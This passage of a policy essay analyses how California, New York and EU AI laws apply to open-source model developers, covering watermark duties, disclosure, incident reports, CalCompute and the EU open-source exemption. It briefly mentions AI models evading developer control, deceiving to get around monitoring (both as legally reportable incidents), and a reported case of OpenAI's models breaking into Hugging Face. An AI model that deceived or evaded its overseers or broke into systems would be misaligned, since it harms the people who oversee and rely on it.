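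Providers don't have to monitor their licensees. The June draft had the same rule, and The Build, a software developer's blog, concluded from it that the licence clause would require almost nothing of people who publish weights under permissive licences. That is probably too optimistic. Many people post modified models under their own names, and an email linking to one could be enough to give the original developer knowledge of it. A volunteer who discovered a violation and sent the notice ten days later would be seven days late and could owe $35,000.

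The act also requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The Build notes that anyone who has the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon, or train it away. It described two possible readings of the draft. Either open models need not meet this requirement, because it applies only as far as is technically feasible, or nobody can lawfully publish them in California. The final text keeps the feasibility limit, and the first reading fits it better. The legislature removed the user threshold partly to reach people who modify open-source systems, which would make little sense if publishing those systems were illegal.

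### The case for revocation

The best argument for mandatory revocation came from WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that helps people record and preserve video evidence. It wrote to Becker four days before the final amendment, asking him to keep the clause. In its experience, marks on AI content disappear mostly after the original provider has complied, when a licensee strips them out or an intermediary reprocesses the file, so the provider's compliance no longer protects anyone. WITNESS also warned that if only some AI content carries marks, people will learn that the marks are unreliable.

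The Assembly committee noted that people had used open-source models to make cheap "nudification" apps, and that fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade pupils circulated at a California middle school in February 2024. It cited a Hong Kong case in which fraudsters used deepfakes of a company's executives in a video call to steal $25.6 million. A hidden watermark might expose such a fraud if someone checks for it, but it does much less for a child whose classmates have already seen the picture. The committee also conceded that screenshots and file compression can remove watermarks fairly easily.

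WITNESS called termination the only tool for stopping a licensee from continuing to run an unmarked system. That was too strong even for the June draft, because a licensee who offered the system to the public would have been a provider with its own duties. Someone who removed the marking and used the model privately would not have been a provider, so the licence clause filled a gap there. The final text also covers private use, because anyone who receives a notice must stop using the system, but the original developer will seldom know about such use.

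Revoking a licence may also do little by itself. The Open Source Initiative leaves open whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, people who already have the files may not need the developer's permission to use them. Someone who runs an illegal image service is unlikely to care whether they have permission. To put pressure on such a person, the earlier versions relied mainly on the state's power to go to court. The final act removes the special provision for court orders against licensees but makes any "violator" liable for $5,000 per violation.

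### Rules that do not depend on control

Lawmakers can place duties on whoever offers a modified model to the public, as open-source organisations have often asked. SB 1000 does this by removing the user threshold, so even a student who posts a retrained image generator must include the marking and provide a free tool for checking it. The act lets small providers direct users to someone else's tool instead.

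California's legislators instead chose an exemption when they revised the state's age-check law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. Their revision, AB 1856, exempts freely licensed operating systems and apps, and makes clear that the duties do not apply to people who only contribute software components.

Hosting sites can stop offering a model even though its developer cannot recall it. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers weights or source code for download must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that lacks the required marking. The rule applies to sites of any size, including GitHub and Hugging Face. The Build warns that cautious sites may block uploads automatically, shut out Californians, or demand a declaration of compliance with every model. Such measures could burden small projects more than the revocation clause would have, because few people will use a model they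 cannot find, even if its licence allows them to.

Making a model harder to find may be good enough when the goal is to mark generated images, because marking is still useful if most images carry a mark. It offers much less protection against the catastrophic harms that frontier laws address, because an attacker who wants a model for hacking a power grid needs only one copy.

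## Disclosure, incident reports and public computing

Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, but its developer can still tell the public and the government what it knows about the model. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act mostly require developers to disclose information. This burdens open projects much less than a release ban or a shutdown duty would, and no major open-source nonprofit appears on the list of SB 53's opponents. SB 53 also revives a plan for a public computing cluster that Mozilla and EleutherAI had praised when it was part of SB 1047.

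### What developers must disclose

The duties in both laws concern "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

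- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law exempts information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't claim the exemption for its model's advice on weapons because a rival's open model already gives the same advice. Open-source advocates, by contrast, would usually take the rival's model into account when assessing marginal risk.

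A nonprofit with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on donated computers would pass only the computation threshold. By the time it released the model, it would have to publish a transparency report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. All this can go in a model card, the description that developers often publish with a model. If the licence allows any use, the nonprofit can write that there are no restrictions. The law does not require the nonprofit to change its terms, so it does not create a licence conflict like the one created by California's rules on marking AI content.

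The nonprofit must also report serious incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It doesn't have to test the model for catastrophic risk or publish a safety plan.

SB 53 also forbids every frontier developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The Attorney General can't fine the nonprofit for breaking the disclosure rules, but an employee punished for making such a report can sue it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the nonprofit must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers,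 but the enacted text does not, so a volunteer who tests models for an open project probably has no protection.

A company with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, adds safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

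New York copied most of these duties in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that takes effect in January 2027. The final law has no whistleblower protection and no longer requires outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
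| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| No retaliation against safety staff | All frontier developers | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Yes | Yes |
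| Summary of risk tests in each transparency report | Large developers | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
| Registration with the state and a share of its costs | Large developers | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | Large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

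New York's act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT) describes the fines as "starting at" that amount.

The penalty clause in New York's registration rule is loosely worded. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without the required filing, but the act never defines "large frontier model". A New York hospital that runs a downloaded model is operating it in the ordinary sense of the word. The hospital should not face a penalty, because only large frontier developers have to file, but clearer wording would have removed this doubt for users of open models.

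Neither law makes developers liable for harm their models cause. The fines are for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow a developer's own safety framework. New York's act also rules out private lawsuits over violations and lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Both laws leave existing legal claims, such as negligence, intact.

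Both laws do little to promote openness as the Open Source Initiative defines it, because a company can comply without publishing its weights, code or training data. A separate California law, which the Legislature summarises in its introduction to SB 53, comes closer because it requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post documentation about their training data.

### Incidents involving other people's copies

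Both laws require reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

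In the power-grid attack, a stranger retrained a company's published model and a patient died. The attack did not meet the laws' definition of a catastrophic risk, because the damage was below $1 billion and a person directed it. It was not a loss of control either, since the model did what the stranger wanted.

Whether the company must report the death may depend on its licence. Under an open licence such as Apache 2.0, anyone may modify the weights, so the stranger's retraining was not unauthorised and the company probably has nothing to report. If the licence prohibited removing safeguards, the retraining was arguably unauthorised and the company would have to report the death. A developer that tries to prevent misuse through its licence may therefore have to report more than one that permits any modification. Legislators probably had stolen weights in mind and did not intend this result.

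The rule on deception also fits closed models better, because it covers only models that deceive their developer. If a published model deceives someone else who is running a copy, the incident does not have to be reported unless it is also one of the other three kinds.

Developers don't have to monitor copies of their models that other people run. In California, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72-hour period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. An earlier draft of SB 53 required large developers to state whether they could promptly shut down copies of a model under their control, but the enacted law has no shutdown clause. The framework only has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so publishing a model's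 weights does not conflict with that requirement.

New York's shorter deadline would still be awkward for an open developer. Suppose that on Monday morning a journalist shows the developer evidence that someone used a retrained copy of its model to make a toxin that killed 60 people. A company with a closed model could search its records for the user's requests, but the open developer has only the journalist's evidence. If that evidence is convincing, the New York report is due on Thursday morning. If more people are in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Both states accept amended reports, so the developer can send what it knows and correct it later.

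Governor Hochul wanted the rules to acknowledge this difficulty. In the signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that a report about a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party" may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. Section 1422 doesn't include this provision, but the omission makes little difference to developers because the section doesn't forbid them to say what they don't know. The memorandum may matter more for deciding whether a retrained copy still counts as one of the original developer's models, which the act leaves unclear. Hochul evidently thought that it could. The state's Department of Financial Services might settle the point by regulation, since Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has broad power to make rules under the act.

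Both states also accept reports from the public. These are especially useful for open models, because the people who run and retrain them are more likely than the developer to see what goes wrong. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Incident reports are confidential. California will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. People who run an open model have to correct any dangerous fault in their own copies, but neither law requires the developer or the state to warn them. An open project would probably post a warning anyway, but requiring one would have suited open models better than requiring a confidential report to a state office.

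### Who took sides on SB 53

The California Senate Rules Committee listed the organisations for and against SB 53 in September 2025. The 48 supporters included AI safety groups, trade unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California. All eight opponents were business associations, including CCIA, which had defended open-source disclaimers in New York. Mozilla and EleutherAI, which had objected to SB 1047 in a 2024 letter with Hugging Face, were on neither list. Nor were the Open Source Initiative, the Linux Foundation or Creative Commons.

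Their absence does not show that they approved of the bill. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether governments should regulate AI, and none of the nonprofits was training a model anywhere near 10^26 operations. A small organisation may also save its effort for bills that threaten its own work. Still, SB 53 does not require developers to give assurances about what other people will do with a model, which is the kind of requirement that drew the strongest objection in the 2024 letter.

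The AI Alliance opposed New York's original bill mainly over provisions that the 2026 amendment removed. Objections to reporting itself came from the wider technology industry. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association whose letter the Senate analysis quotes, argued that SB 53 would make developers spend time and money on hypothetical misuse instead of demonstrable harm. It also warned that startups would face a heavy administrative burden and that attackers could exploit published weaknesses.

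Some of the letter's objections do not apply to the enacted law. The letter criticised a $100 million cost threshold that the law doesn't contain, and it called the safety framework impractical, but developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't need one. The nonprofit in the earlier example could prepare its transparency report in an afternoon. The concern about attackers is more serious. The law lets developers redact details to protect public safety, but redaction protects an open model less because attackers can test the weights themselves, although a published list of weaknesses would still save them work.

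SB 53's sponsors argued that it followed the advice of a working group Newsom set up after the veto. The group recommended openness about risks and safeguards, protection for whistleblowers, and an incident system combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. The sponsors also said the bill required very little beyond what large companies already did voluntarily. That keeps compliance costs low, but also raises the question of how much the bill adds. In the bill's findings, the legislature answered that some companies' reports were inconsistent or insufficient.

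Disclosure and incident reporting have a bigger limitation for open models. A large company could honestly report that its new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons and then lawfully publish the weights, if its own framework allowed it. If someone later used the model in an attack, the incident report could influence only the company's next release.

The disclosure rules also depend on enforcement. California's Department of Justice told legislators that it could not carry out its part of SB 53 without extra funding, and that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff.

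### CalCompute

Nonprofits usually can't train larger models because they lack computing power. A public cluster could let researchers train open models without depending on a technology company for money or machines. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus has already trained models this way. An opinion article published by CalMatters (2025) compared public computing with the US Postal Service and broadband, and urged legislators not to abandon the plan for a public cluster along with SB 1047.

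SB 53 calls for a plan to build a computing cluster called CalCompute. A consortium of 14 people would design it and recommend who could use it, what it should cost and how to pay for it. The state would own and host the cluster, preferably within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. According to the Senate analysis, the aim is to widen access to computing for AI research and safety testing.

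Safety testing is probably a more realistic use of public computing for a small project than training, because it takes far less computing. If researchers also shared their test software, a volunteer group could check a model for dangerous abilities without hiring specialists or renting machines. Running the tests would also help the group defend itself against a negligence claim.

The law doesn't guarantee that open-source projects will benefit. Its goals include research for the public good and wider access to computing, but it doesn't require the cluster's users to publish their models. The sponsors described the cluster as a resource for academics and startups in California, which leaves out most volunteers and foreign groups such as LAION. Universities, research institutions and national laboratories get four of the consortium's seats, technology experts four, trade unions three, and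 public-interest groups three. No seat is reserved for the open-source community, which would have had one on SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models.

Using CalCompute would not exempt a project from SB 53. New York's act does exempt the state's own public computing consortium, Empire AI, but a nonprofit that only used its machines would probably still be covered if it trained a frontier model.

The plan for CalCompute takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group campaigning for the cluster, reported on its undated website that the legislature had not yet provided any money and that nobody had been appointed to the consortium. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for May 28 listed five items for the agency, and none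 concerned CalCompute, though the money could have come through another part of the budget. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027.

California's public universities and colleges are considering building their own data centres. According to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), the community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, which they expect to cost a fraction of what commercial services charge. The University of California is considering something similar, while continuing to buy ChatGPT for its students. Colleges can't run ChatGPT on their own machines, so an in-house alternative would probably use open-weight models. The data centres would therefore help colleges use open models, but nonprofits would still need computing to train new ones.

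## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act also requires developers to disclose information about their models, but unlike the laws of California and New York, it exempts some open-source developers from part of the documentation. Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future campaigned for this exemption in 2023, together with GitHub, Hugging Face and others. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which have the heaviest duties.

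### How the exemption entered the Act

The European Commission's first proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use and had no rules for general-purpose models. A model is one component of an AI system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. In 2022 the member states' governments drafted duties for general-purpose AI that would have applied to open-source projects too.

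Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline of the negotiations, records these reactions. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution called regulating open-source general-purpose AI an "unusual, and harmful, step" and wanted rules only for its high-risk uses. The Mozilla Foundation proposed exempting models released openly and not as a commercial service, if the developer gave companies building on them the information they needed to comply with the Act. Ten civil society groups, in a letter that the Future of Life Institute published, wanted duties on developers, arguing that the few developers of such systems were all "very well-resourced", although one of them, EleutherAI, was then an unincorporated group of volunteers.

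By March 2023, negotiators in the European Parliament had drafted an exemption for free and open-source AI components, but its last sentence excluded general-purpose models. In April 2023, eight organisations sent four members of the Parliament a joint letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, asking them to delete that sentence. The signatories were the six organisations named above plus OpenForum Europe and Wikimedia. They accepted rules for commercial products and high-risk uses, but not for people who only publish a model so that others can study it.

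Their most striking example was EleutherAI's Pythia project, which had published 154 versions of each of 16 models. If each version needed its own entry in an EU database, EleutherAI would have had to make 16 × 154 = 2,464 registrations. The versions are snapshots saved during each model's training, so a regulator could reasonably have asked for only 16 entries. The European Commission later took roughly that approach, and now treats all versions that a developer derives from one large training run as a single model.

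The Parliament kept the sentence when it adopted its position in June 2023. Under that position, open-source general-purpose models would have had the same duties as all others.

### The five requests of July 2023

The six organisations replied in July with a longer paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They objected mainly to the Parliament's Article 28b, which set out duties for "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose models. They wrote that a quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law, and that volunteer projects have neither. They also objected that independent auditors cost money, even though anyone can already examine an open model. They added that groups training on borrowed computers cannot measure their energy use, and that a project with no formal organisation could not be sure of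 keeping documents for ten years.

| Request | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | Granted, but in a non-binding recital: they are the software and data of an AI system, including models |
| State that developing open components together and posting them in public repositories does not bring developers under the Act | Mostly refused for general-purpose models |
| Create an AI Office that works with the open-source community | Largely granted: the Commission has an AI Office, and the Open Source Initiative helped draft its code of practice |
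| Let researchers test systems in real-world conditions to a limited extent | Partly granted: the Act exempts models made only for research, but a developer who puts a model into service during product testing loses the protection for testing |
| Set basic duties for all foundation models on the market and heavier ones for a smaller group | Granted in outline |

The refusal of the request about repositories matters most to nonprofits. The March 2023 draft stated that posting a component in an open repository should not count as placing it on the market. The final recital, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, states that posting a component does not in itself count as "monetisation". This protects developers much less, because they can place a model on the market without charging for it. The Commission's guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as an example of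 placing it on the market.

The upload must still be part of a commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), by researchers at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation, calls the limits of that term "a somewhat open question". General EU guidance on product law says that nonprofits can act commercially, but that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. A research institute that publishes a new model every few months can't be certain whether its releases count.

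The paper's last request had more success. It proposed that every foundation model on the market should meet basic requirements on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The remaining requirements would have applied only to models that companies deploy commercially or that exceed a threshold. (Somewhat inconsistently, the paper included the clause on independent auditors, to which it had objected, among the basic requirements.) The final Act also has two tiers. It requires less of most open-source developers than the paper's basic tier would have, since they need not prepare technical documentation or assess risks, but it may apply to developers who only upload a model.

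It is hard to establish how much credit the coalition deserves. Open Future points out that in October 2023 the Commission suggested a two-tier compromise resembling the paper's. In a forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a member of the organisation's staff who had previously worked for the EU wrote of having been "responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI". Both accounts come from participants. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had also proposed an exemption for unpaid open-source systems in 2022, before the coalition wrote its letter.

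### What the law lifts and what it leaves

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibitions in Article 5, or have transparency duties under Article 50. Those duties include telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking generated images. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for the Linux Foundation's European branch, explains how little of the exemption remains after these exceptions. An open-source spam filter is exempt but would have no duties under the Act anyway, while an open-source chatbot is not exempt because it has transparency duties.

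Article 53 deals with general-purpose models. It requires every provider to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model;
- give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but also exempts open-source providers. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data. According to *Recital 104* on the European Commission's website, this is because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the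 developer respected copyright.

A provider whose model has systemic risk gets no exemption. The recital states only that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt it. This is easy to defend for the extra safety duties, since publishing weights neither tests a model for dangers nor reduces them. The case for also requiring the ordinary documentation is less obvious, because an open release supplies some of the same information whatever the model's size. But weights do not show how the developer trained the model or the results of the developer's tests, and a regulator would want to know both about a dangerous model.

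### The Commission's conditions

The Act does not define open source, which leaves the Commission some freedom to interpret the term, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) set conditions on the licence, the published material and payment. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require people to credit the developer and to share modified versions on similar terms. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate licence for some commercial uses, or restricts users above a certain size. But the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions, based on objective criteria, on uses that would pose a significant risk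 to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Developers may also verify users, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities, its limitations and what someone needs to build it into a system. The developer does not have to publish the training code. A model can therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, both because its licence bans some dangerous uses and because nobody outside the developer could rebuild it.

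The developer must not make money from access to the model. The Commission counts several indirect methods as payment, such as offering the model only on a website with advertisements or selling support that the model needs to work. It allows optional paid support and premium versions. The guidelines are more permissive than the recital, which lists technical support as a form of monetisation without specifying whether the support must be compulsory to count.

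The guidelines are stricter than the recital about personal data. The recital, like the product liability directive, lets a developer use such data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, while the guidelines mention only security. A nonprofit that asks for an email address before each download, so it can warn users about incompatible updates, would satisfy the recital but might lose the exemption under the guidelines.

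### Three releases under the rules

The guide by Hugging Face and its partners gives OLMo 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as an example of a partly exempt model, and Meta's Llama 3-8B as an example of an open-weight model that gets no exemption. In August 2025, Hugging Face and its partners knew of no model with systemic risk under a free licence, so the last column below describes a hypothetical one.

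| Duty | OLMo 2 | Llama 3-8B | Free model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

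The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 2's data and training code as well as its weights. The summary of training data should therefore be easy to write, though it must follow the AI Office's template and appear wherever the institute distributes the model. The template requires full disclosure of publicly available datasets but only limited detail about commercially licensed data, so a developer that trains on public data has more to report than one that licenses its data from publishers.

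The copyright policy may take more work. Under the Commission's code of practice, one way to comply, developers who collect web pages themselves should respect paywalls and machine-readable opt-outs. Developers should also name a contact for complaints and take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works.

The institute might avoid even these duties by arguing that OLMo 2 is a research model. The guide suggests that releases "primarily" meant as scientific artefacts are outside the Act, but Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the "sole purpose". An open licence weakens the argument because it lets a bank use the model as freely as a university. A research-only licence would strengthen it but would disqualify the model from the open-source exemption. A nonprofit that chose such a licence and failed to persuade the Commission that its model was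 solely for research would have all the ordinary duties.

Meta's licence for Llama 3-8B requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which is the kind of size limit the guidelines reject. Meta could gain the exemption by removing this and other restrictions, but it would save little by doing so because it has a large legal department. Losing the exemption would be harder for BigScience, the research collaboration that released the BLOOM model under a licence banning certain harmful uses. Such a licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard, but it might satisfy the Commission if each ban is proportionate to a serious risk.

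OLMo 2 and Llama 3-8B reached the market before 2 August 2025, so their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain old models where that is impossible or where they no longer have information about the training data.

If the Swiss consortium behind Apertus trained a successor above the systemic-risk threshold and published everything under the Apache 2.0 licence, the consortium's coordinator would usually count as the provider. The coordinator would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, write all the documentation and take on the safety duties.

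The consortium could argue that its model is far less capable than the best models, an option the guide calls useful for very large research models. It could not rely on having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission says that safeguards generally do not change a model's classification. Once the weights were public, it also could not use some of the measures suggested in the code of practice, such as monitoring what users type and giving access only to vetted people. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would still work after release, at least until someone trained the model on that material.

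Cybersecurity would matter mainly before a model is published, because anyone can download its files afterwards. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, but it would have to act before release to keep a dangerous open model out of circulation.

An organisation that retrained the model heavily enough to pass the one-third threshold would become the provider of the new version, because the Commission thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes affect the risk. Removing the model's refusals falls far short of that threshold, so the consortium would have to consider that change in its own assessment.

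The consortium could try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. A European company that built the model into a product anyway would then become the model's provider and would have to give the authorities documentation about a model it had not trained.

### The dispute over acceptable-use policies

The code of practice is voluntary, but the Commission expects developers who do not follow it to explain how they comply by other means, and warns that they may get more requests for information. An open project that could not sign the code without changing its licence would therefore be at a disadvantage.

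The first two drafts required developers to prohibit certain uses and to have an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users may and may not do. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, this contradicted the rule that an open-source licence must not discriminate against any field of activity. The organisation added that the restrictions would achieve little because downstream users could remove or ignore them.

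The Open Source Initiative joined the drafting in 2024 and raised the issue after the first draft. When the second draft did not fix it, the initiative and allied organisations wrote to the chairs of the drafting groups. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, met both objections. OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025) reports that developers could now answer "none exists" when the form asked for their acceptable-use policy. The duty to prohibit copyright infringement no longer applied to models under free and open-source licences.

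The final code is slightly stricter. A developer of an open model must tell users in its documentation, such as the model card, that copyright law prohibits infringing uses. The developer does not have to add this prohibition to the licence, because the law already binds users. California took a similar approach a year later, when it replaced mandatory licence terms with notices in SB 1000.

The changes helped some open-source developers more than others. Developers whose open-source models pose no systemic risk are exempt from the documentation that the form covers, so they never needed an acceptable-use policy to comply with the Act. The change to the form helps exempt developers who want to sign that part of the code anyway, and developers of very large open models, who are not exempt. The copyright change helps every open-source provider, since all of them need a copyright policy.

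Closed companies benefited as well. In the forum discussion, a commenter called Mark asked whether the policies had become optional for everyone, which would please the large AI companies. The initiative's staff member confirmed that they had, and would have been content with an exemption for open source alone, but thought it pointless to copy existing legal prohibitions into every licence. The staff member added that such policies make sense when a company runs a model as a service but are practically unenforceable when people run it themselves.

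That is a good argument against relying on these policies to stop criminals. The policies can still help a lawful business see which uses the developer has not tested, but the developer can list those uses in the documentation without forbidding anything.

### Since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Because the higher figure applies, a nonprofit with a budget of €2 million faces the same €15 million maximum as a company with a turnover of €500 million, though its actual fine would presumably be far lower. California and New York, by contrast, can fine only large developers for disclosure failures.

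The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have checked whether the rules apply, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. It is unclear whether any of these requests went to the publisher of an open model. An open-source provider could answer many of the questions by showing that it is exempt, but it would need evidence that its licence, published material and business model meet the conditions.

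CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. The political pressure to be tougher has come from an incident involving closed models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the Parliament who had received the 2023 letter, urged the office to use its powers more actively after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

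高 also describes three new complaint channels: one for the public, one for companies that build on general-purpose models, and one for whistleblowers. The channel for companies could test the exemption. A startup that cannot get documentation for a supposedly open model could complain that the licence is too restrictive to qualify, and the AI Office would then have to decide how the exemption's conditions apply to that licence.

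The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the exemption for models. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Article 53. The package did postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including open-source ones, to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems, so the ban applies even to those released under a free licence.

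### A loophole or a formality

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, published a brief, signed by many researchers, that opposed exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act. According to Open Future, the brief argued that without rules for developers, companies could profit from what others build on their models while avoiding responsibility for their own choices of data and design. The brief did not discuss open source separately. Its argument applies much better to a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers than to a nonprofit that earns nothing from its weights.

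Under the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a company can release its model under Apache 2.0, sell optional hosting, and keep its training methods secret, except for what it must disclose in the required public summary of training content. If the model poses no systemic risk, the company does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The EU's product liability rules are stricter because they can treat a free release as commercial.

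In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the exclusion "largely formal", because the copyright and training-data duties remain. It also considers the Act's idea of open source so minimal that companies can present restricted models as open, a practice known as "open washing", and cites Meta's Llama models among its examples. Under the 2025 guidelines, models with restrictive licences usually do not qualify for the exemption. The complaint that a model can qualify even if nobody outside the company could reproduce it remains unresolved.

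The exemption's effect then depends largely on how detailed the training summary must be. Mark, the forum commenter, had predicted in a co-written paper that the meaning of "sufficiently detailed" would "literally become a million dollar question". If the AI Office accepts vague summaries, a company can obtain the exemption while revealing little more than its weights. A demanding standard would add almost no work for well-documented projects, since they have already published the details.

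The criticism that the exemption is too narrow is strongest for AI systems, because Article 2(12) removes almost none of the duties a free system would otherwise have. The exemption for models removes substantial work, since a volunteer group outside Europe does not have to find and pay a representative there or keep a file ready for the authorities. Engler and Andrea Renda, writing for the Centre for European Policy Studies in 2022, wanted to fully exempt anyone who posts a system for free download and regulate only those who deploy it. That would have been simpler for nonprofits, but it would also have freed the publishers of the most capable open models from any duty to assess them.

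The exemption makes compliance harder for downstream companies. Suppose a firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use, on an exempt model. The firm has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements, but the model's developer need not tell it how the model was tested or give it the usual information package. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards warned about this gap when EU governments were drafting their first rules for general-purpose AI, noting that a company using someone else's model almost certainly lacks access to the training and testing data.

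The coalition's own paper supports her concern, stating that understanding how an AI system works in practice requires knowing how its developer trained it. Nonprofits such as EleutherAI publish that information anyway. Mozilla's 2022 proposal would have required other developers to give downstream companies what those companies needed to comply before claiming an exemption. The final Act requires these developers to provide instructions and a description of the model's abilities and limits, but not its test results.

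## US federal proposals of 2026: testing, approval and limits on open weights

None of the rules described so far requires a developer to get a government's permission before publishing a model. In 2026 the US government began reviewing the most capable models before release, and members of Congress proposed laws that would let the government block their release. That summer, officials considered restricting Americans' access to weights that Chinese companies had already published. Nearly all the known responses from open-source organisations concern the possible restrictions on Chinese weights, although a power to block releases could determine whether any American open model near the frontier is published.

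### The June order and its voluntary review

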